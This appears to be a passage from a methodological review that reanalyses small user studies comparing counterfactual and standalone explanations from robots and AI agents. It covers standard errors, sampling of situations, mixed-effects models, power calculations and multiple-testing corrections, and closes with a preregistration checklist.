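Cruz and colleagues reported that non-experts preferred changed-action counterfactuals and experts preferred standalone explanations, but they did not test whether either difference could be due to chance. A rough test using their published means and SDs gives some support for the non-experts' preference and less for the experts'. Both preferences look weaker when the test accounts for the small number of situations.

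### Testing the robot trial's differences

The standard error of a difference depends on how many ratings went into each average. The paper does not give those counts, so we have to estimate them. Each of the 84 non-experts rated four explanations of each type, and about half of these would by chance have used percentages. That gives about 168 ratings per average for non-experts and about 44 for the 22 experts.

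For the non-experts' ratings of percentages, the standard error is then √(2.93²/168 + 2.63²/168), or 0.30 points. The same calculation for all four comparisons gives:

| Group and wording | Changed-action minus standalone | Standard error | t-score | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, Q-values | 1.12 | 0.27 | 4.2 | 0.46 |
| Non-experts, percentages | 0.63 | 0.30 | 2.1 | 0.23 |
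| Experts, Q-values | −0.15 | 0.44 | −0.3 | −0.07 |
| Experts, percentages | −0.43 | 0.25 | −1.7 | −0.37 |

On these figures, the non-experts' preference is clear for Q-values but barely significant for percentages (p ≈ 0.04). Neither difference among experts is significant, so the trial does not show that experts prefer standalone explanations.

The number of participants is slightly uncertain. The number of ratings in a t-test can be calculated from its t-score and p-value, and this gives 218 people for each of the eight situations in the published table. Only 183 should have remained after the exclusions for speed, so the tests seem to include at least 35 people the researchers meant to drop. If the averages include them too, the true counts are a little higher than 168 and 44.

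### Why 168 ratings are not 168 people

The calculation above treats every rating as if it came from a different person, but each non-expert supplied about two of the 168 ratings in each average. Two ratings by one person are not independent, because someone who gives one explanation a 9 will probably rate the next one highly too.

Some people rate more generously than others, which can make the true error smaller or larger than the simple formula suggests. In the robot trial, everyone rated both types, so a generous person raised both averages and had little effect on the difference between them. If half of the variance in ratings came from generosity, and everyone had rated exactly two answers of each type in percentages, the standard error would fall from 0.30 to 0.21 and the t-score would rise from 2.1 to 2.9.

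If 42 people had instead each rated four standalone explanations and 42 others had each rated four counterfactuals, there would still be 168 ratings of each type, but differences in how generously people rate would no longer cancel out. The variance of each average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. With m = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5. The standard error becomes 0.48, and the t-score drops to 1.3.

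People may also differ in how much they like counterfactuals, which adds error in either design. With 84 people, this is a minor problem, since an SD of 1 point in that preference would raise the standard error only from 0.21 to 0.24.

### Four situations are a small sample

The number of situations is a bigger problem. Each type of explanation appeared with only four moves, and no move appeared with both types, so the counterfactuals' lead could have come from the particular moves they were paired with.

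The standard error can include this source of chance. If R is the number of ratings per type, σ their SD, k the number of situations per type and τ the SD of the situations' own average ratings, then:

Standard error = √(2σ²/R + 2τ²/k)

For non-experts and percentages, the first term is 0.09. If situations vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the second term is 2/4, or 0.50. Including it raises the standard error from 0.30 to 0.77, so chance could easily produce a difference of 0.63 points (t ≈ 0.8).

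Recruiting more people barely helps, because it shrinks only the first term:

| Situations per type | Standard error, 168 ratings per type | Standard error, 1,680 ratings per type |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

With four situations per type, even a million participants would leave a standard error of 0.71. Spreading the same 168 ratings over 16 situations per type would reduce that error far more than collecting ten times as many ratings of the original four.

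The value of 1 point is an assumption, but the published t-scores suggest that situations did vary a lot. Dividing each t-score by the square root of the number of ratings shows how far the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, in SDs. For the answers with percentages, across all participants:

| Setting | Standalone | Changed-action |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Simulated navigation | 1.21 | 2.36 |
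| Sorting arm | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Real Nao | 0.79 | 2.29 |

Changed-action answers did better in three settings and worse for the robot arm. The arm's changed-action answer also quoted the lowest chance of success of the four (60.8%), so people may have been reacting to that low chance. The figures are crude because each average is divided by its own SD, so an answer scores higher when people agree about it. Still, treating the four settings as the sample gives changed-action answers an average advantage of 0.69, with a standard error of 0.42 (p ≈ 0.2). The results vary too much across the four settings to predict the result in a fifth.

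This problem affects the gap between experts and non-experts less, because both groups rated the same moves and a move that everyone liked would shift both groups' results equally. With percentages, the groups' preferences differ by 1.06 points, with a standard error of 0.39 (t ≈ 2.7). The evidence that the groups differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for either group's preference, but the doubts about self-rated expertise remain, and some moves may have appealed to one group more than the other.

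### Analysing people and situations together

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Wells (1999) uses the term "stimulus sampling" for including several instances of a category in an experiment, and argues that researchers need it whenever the instances might differ. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny observe that analyses seldom take the sampling of stimuli into account, despite many warnings. Wolsiefer explains in a paper on implicit measures that an analysis that ignores this sampling can support conclusions about new people only if they see exactly the same stimuli. In the robot trial, the new people would have to see the same eight moves.

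The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, as in the driving study. For person p rating situation s, a suitable model is:

rating = b₀ + b₁C + uₚ + vₚC + wₛ + zₛC + e

C is 1 for a counterfactual and 0 for a standalone explanation, so b₁ is the average preference for counterfactuals. The other terms describe ways in which a rating can depart from the average:

- uₚ is the person's general generosity, and vₚ is that person's extra liking for counterfactuals.
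- wₛ is the general appeal of the situation, and zₛ is the extra benefit of a counterfactual in that situation.
- e is whatever remains, including careless answers.

Researchers often leave out vₚ and zₛ to simplify the model. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found in simulations that this can lead to "catastrophically inflated" rates of false positives when people or items appear in more than one condition. If counterfactuals help in some situations and harm in others, a lucky selection of situations looks like a general benefit under the simpler model.

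In the robot trial, no move had both types of explanation, so no statistical model can separate a move's general appeal from the benefit of its counterfactual explanation. Counterbalancing makes this separation possible and also removes wₛ from the comparison, leaving only the variation in zₛ.

### How many people

Power is the probability that a trial will produce a significant result if a difference of a given size really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two separate groups that each give one rating per person, the number needed in each group is:

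n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the standardised difference, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power target. Because 1.96 and 0.84 add up to 2.8, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero for the trial to reach that power.

If each person rates both types, the total number of people is:

n = 15.7 × (1 − r) / d²

In this formula, r is the correlation between a person's two ratings. With r = 0.5, the numbers are:

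| Standardised difference | Separate groups, people in each | Same people rate both, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.23 (the robot trial's non-experts, percentages) | 307 | 154 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 785 |

The second row uses the unrounded difference of 0.226. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) gives 64 per group for a difference of 0.5, because the software used there allows for the extra uncertainty from estimating the SD. Free programs such as G*Power make that adjustment automatically.

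Choosing d is hard. In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) warn against copying it from an earlier trial, because small studies with interesting results tend to overestimate effects. They also warn against using the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because the true difference may be smaller still. They recommend deriving a range of plausible values from outside evidence. In the driving study by Gyevnar and colleagues, explanation types differed by at most about 0.2 SD, and a trial planned for a difference of that size would need about 390 people in each group. A team repeating the robot trial can't count on finding 0.63 points again.

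Researchers can also choose a sample size for precision instead of significance. If ratings have an SD of 2.78, as the non-experts' did, estimating a difference to within 0.3 points takes about 660 people in each group. This approach suits trials that might find no difference, because only a narrow confidence interval can show that two explanations are about equally good.

### How many situations

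These formulas deal only with the sampling of people. In a counterbalanced trial with n people and k situations, where everyone sees every situation once, the standard error is approximately:

Standard error = √(z²/k + v²/n + 4e²/(nk))

The letters z, v and e now stand for the SDs of the corresponding terms in the mixed-effects model. Suppose the benefit of a counterfactual varies between situations with an SD of 0.5 and between people with an SD of 1, and the remaining error has an SD of 2. Detecting a difference of 0.63 points with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.22.

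| People | Situations | Ratings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 8 | 672 | 0.26 |
| 168 | 8 | 1,344 | 0.22 |
| 84 | 16 | 1,344 | 0.20 |

Doubling the number of situations helps slightly more here than doubling the number of people. It also makes the survey twice as long for each person, so a team might instead write 16 situations and show each participant eight. With so few situations, the true power is a little lower than these figures, because the team must also estimate how much situations vary.

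Real designs are often more complicated. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives power calculations for the main ways of combining people with stimuli. Simulation works for any design. Trial planners simulate ratings from the model with assumed standard deviations and a known preference, run the planned analysis, repeat both steps a thousand times and count how often the result is significant.

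### Small trials that find something exaggerate it

A trial with low power will probably miss a real difference. If its result is statistically significant, the estimated difference is likely to be much too large, because only an unusually large estimate can pass the significance threshold.

Gelman and Carlin call the average overestimate among significant results the exaggeration ratio. At 80% power it is only 1.12. It becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and below about 10%, significant results also have a substantial chance of having the wrong sign. One study they examine found a swing of 17 percentage points in women's voting preferences over the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1. They considered 2 points a generous guess at the true effect. On that assumption, the study had 6% power, and a significant result would exaggerate the effect almost tenfold on average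 and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, is surprised that Gelman now describes calculations of these errors as mainly rhetorical and would not use them in practice, since the 2014 article recommends them both before and after data collection. The exact exaggeration ratio depends on a guess about the true effect. With little guesswork, though, researchers can work out the smallest difference that could have been significant and judge whether a true difference that large is believable.

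The smart-home study by Trapp and colleagues had 17 participants. In a paired comparison of that size, the average difference must be at least 0.51 SDs to be significant. If the true preference were 0.23 SDs, about 85% of such trials would find no significant difference, and any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true value.

The study collected 102 rankings, six from each person. If one person's rankings correlate at 0.3, the 102 contain about as much information as 41 independent ones, and the margin of error for the share of people who rank one type first is about 15 percentage points either way. Trapp and colleagues report no significance tests, although they describe one preference as "significantly stronger". Their conclusions about context also rely on subsets of the six scenes. They say causal explanations did especially well in the first two scenes,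 which they describe as time-sensitive or straightforward. Time pressure could explain this, but so could anything else those scenes had in common, including coming first.

Another small comparison comes from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (Zhang, 2022). The 34 participants told a simulated rescue robot which characteristics of a victim mattered most, then supervised it as it chose which victim to save. For 17 of them, the robot explained each choice in two parts. In the "consequential" part, a standalone explanation, it named the victim it would rescue and the characteristic that had decided the choice. In the other part, a changed-circumstance counterfactual, it said that it would have saved someone else if the participant had ranked the characteristics differently.

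Afterwards, the 17 people chose the better part on four points:

| Which part… | Consequential | Counterfactual | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| is easier to understand | 9 | 8 | 1.0 |
| helps more with understanding causes | 3 | 14 | 0.013 |
| better shows that the robot understood my values | 6 | 11 | 0.33 |
| helps more with predicting the robot | 8 | 9 | 1.0 |

The p-values come from treating each row as 17 coin tosses and are not Zhang's. Zhang ran a single test on the scores for the two parts and found no significant difference (p = 0.27), but still concluded that counterfactuals were better overall. The one clear result, 14 choices out of 17, has a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 96%, so the true share could be anything from a modest majority to nearly everyone. Participants had also seen the two parts only together, and some had not always had time to read the second.

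Zhang also makes the opposite mistake in the thesis, concluding that explanations "do not affect the experienced control". Participants rated their feeling of control over the robot at 3.10 out of 5 with explanations and 3.12 without. But with 17 people in each group, the confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.4 points either way, so explanations could still have a useful benefit or do noticeable harm.

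### Correcting for several tests

The chance of at least one false positive grows with the number of tests. *Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of user studies in human-robot interaction, calculates that it reaches 23% with five independent tests at the 5% level. With 26 tests, it would be 74%.

Holm's correction is a common remedy. Researchers sort the p-values of a family of m tests from smallest to largest, multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and stop at the first result above 0.05. Everything before that point remains significant. For Zhang's four questions, the smallest p-value becomes 0.013 × 4 = 0.052, so even the result about causes is narrowly non-significant. In the robot trial's four comparisons of explanation types, the non-experts' preference with Q-values remains clearly significant, but the p-value for their preference with percentages rises to 0.039 × 3,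 or about 0.12.

Winikoff used Holm's correction when comparing explanations with no explanation, but reported uncorrected p-values for contrastive against full explanations. Treating each outcome as its own family gives:

| Outcome | Tests | Significant before correction | Significant after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side preference | 6 | Situations 1 to 4 | Situations 1 to 4 |
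| Trust | 2 | Both systems | Both systems (0.017 and 0.042) |
| Perceived understanding | 6 | Situation 2 | None (0.24) |
| Confidence that the system acted correctly | 6 | Situations 1 and 2 | Situation 1 only (0.032) |
| Explanation quality | 6 | None | None |
| Level of detail | 6 | None | None |

The preferences, including the two for full explanations, remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The trust results do too, but only because the correction covers just two comparisons. If all 26 comparisons between the groups are corrected together, excluding the side-by-side choices, none remains significant, and the smallest corrected p-value is 0.14.

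The finding that full explanations reduced people's confidence in the system is also less secure than it looks. Its p-values of 0.010 and 0.012 seem to be corrected for comparing three groups, but not for testing six situations. Correcting for the six situations as well would raise both to about 0.06.

Neither choice of family of tests is obviously right. For someone who wants to know whether contrastive explanations increase trust, only two tests are relevant, and correcting them for tests of a separate question about detail would be too strict. But a general claim that contrastive explanations "work" could be based on any of the 26 tests, which is another reason to fix the main outcome in advance.

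### How large are trials with robots?

Most trials are too small to reliably detect the differences that are likely to exist. *Crisis Ahead?* examined meta-analyses of research on people and robots. In four of these, the median study had between 21 and 37 people, and most effects were small to moderate. A trial that splits 21 people into two groups has roughly 20% power to detect a standardised difference of 0.5, and one that splits 37 has just over 30%. A small trial can still have enough power if each person rates both types of explanation. With 37 people whose two ratings correlate at 0.5, the power to detect the same difference is more than 80%.

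Sample sizes are similar in human-computer interaction. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier count of user studies at CHI, the field's leading conference, where the median sample was 20 participants and three-quarters of studies had about 46 or fewer.

Few researchers explain how they chose their sample sizes. Bartlett and colleagues looked at 68 papers with experiments from two robotics conferences in 2019 and 2020. Only five reported a power analysis, and two of those did it after collecting the data.

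Power can also differ between outcomes in a single trial. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) calculated that 25 participants would clearly support its hypothesis about errors in a difficult task only 41% of the time, compared with 90% for ratings of how efficient the interaction was. Power calculations made after a trial are often too optimistic because they tend to use the trial's own estimates. Even so, a researcher who chose a sample size based only on the efficiency ratings would have learned much less from the error count.

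### What small trials do well

A requirement of 64 people per group would rule out most hospital wards, school classes and ships' crews. Bartlett and colleagues accept that a small study can be worthwhile when the relevant people are scarce or the topic is new, as long as the researchers report its power and word their conclusions cautiously. Their concern about small studies is partly ethical, because a trial that cannot answer its question wastes its participants' time.

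Small trials work well for finding problems. If a sentence confuses one user in ten, a trial with 17 participants has an 83% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁷) of including at least one person it confuses. If it confuses one in three, five participants are enough for an 87% chance. Researchers can then rewrite the sentence without a precise estimate of how many users it confuses.

In the smart-home study's clearest result, participants rated the language of the causal explanations 4.24 and that of the counterfactuals 2.94. Trapp and colleagues don't report how much this difference varied from person to person, but even if its standard deviation was as large as 2 points, a gap of 1.30 would be significant with 17 people. The counterfactuals could have been worded more simply. One about a locked door, for example, said "not before 8:30 a.m." instead of "after 8:30". The counterfactuals scored slightly higher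 for content (3.65 against 3.53), but that difference is far too small to interpret.

Zhang's four-person pilot was useful too. Everyone got full marks on the first set of questions about the rescue, so the test could not have shown any benefit from explanations. Zhang made the robot faster, added victims and rewrote the questions. In the main study, some people then had too little time to read the explanations. A second pilot with another four people would probably have revealed this.

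Pilots are much less useful for estimating the size of a preference. An estimate from four people would be almost pure noise, and a team that used it to plan the main trial could recruit ten times too many or too few participants.

### A checklist for preregistration and reporting

Before collecting data, researchers should register:

- the claim they are testing, the main outcome and the family of tests that belongs to it
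- the smallest difference the trial is designed to detect, with the evidence that such a difference is plausible
- the planned numbers of people, situations and ratings per person, and the SDs and correlations behind them
- how they chose the situations, and what wider set these are meant to represent
- the full statistical model, including whether the effect of explanation type can vary between people and between situations
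- the rules for excluding people and for deciding when to stop recruiting

When they report the trial, they should include:

- the number of people and ratings behind every average and every test, after exclusions
- the difference between explanation types with its confidence interval, whether or not it is significant
- the same difference for each situation, so that readers can see any reversals
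- every test they ran, with corrected and uncorrected p-values
- any departure from the registered plan, with the reason
- for a trial that fell short of its planned size, the smallest difference it could reliably have detected
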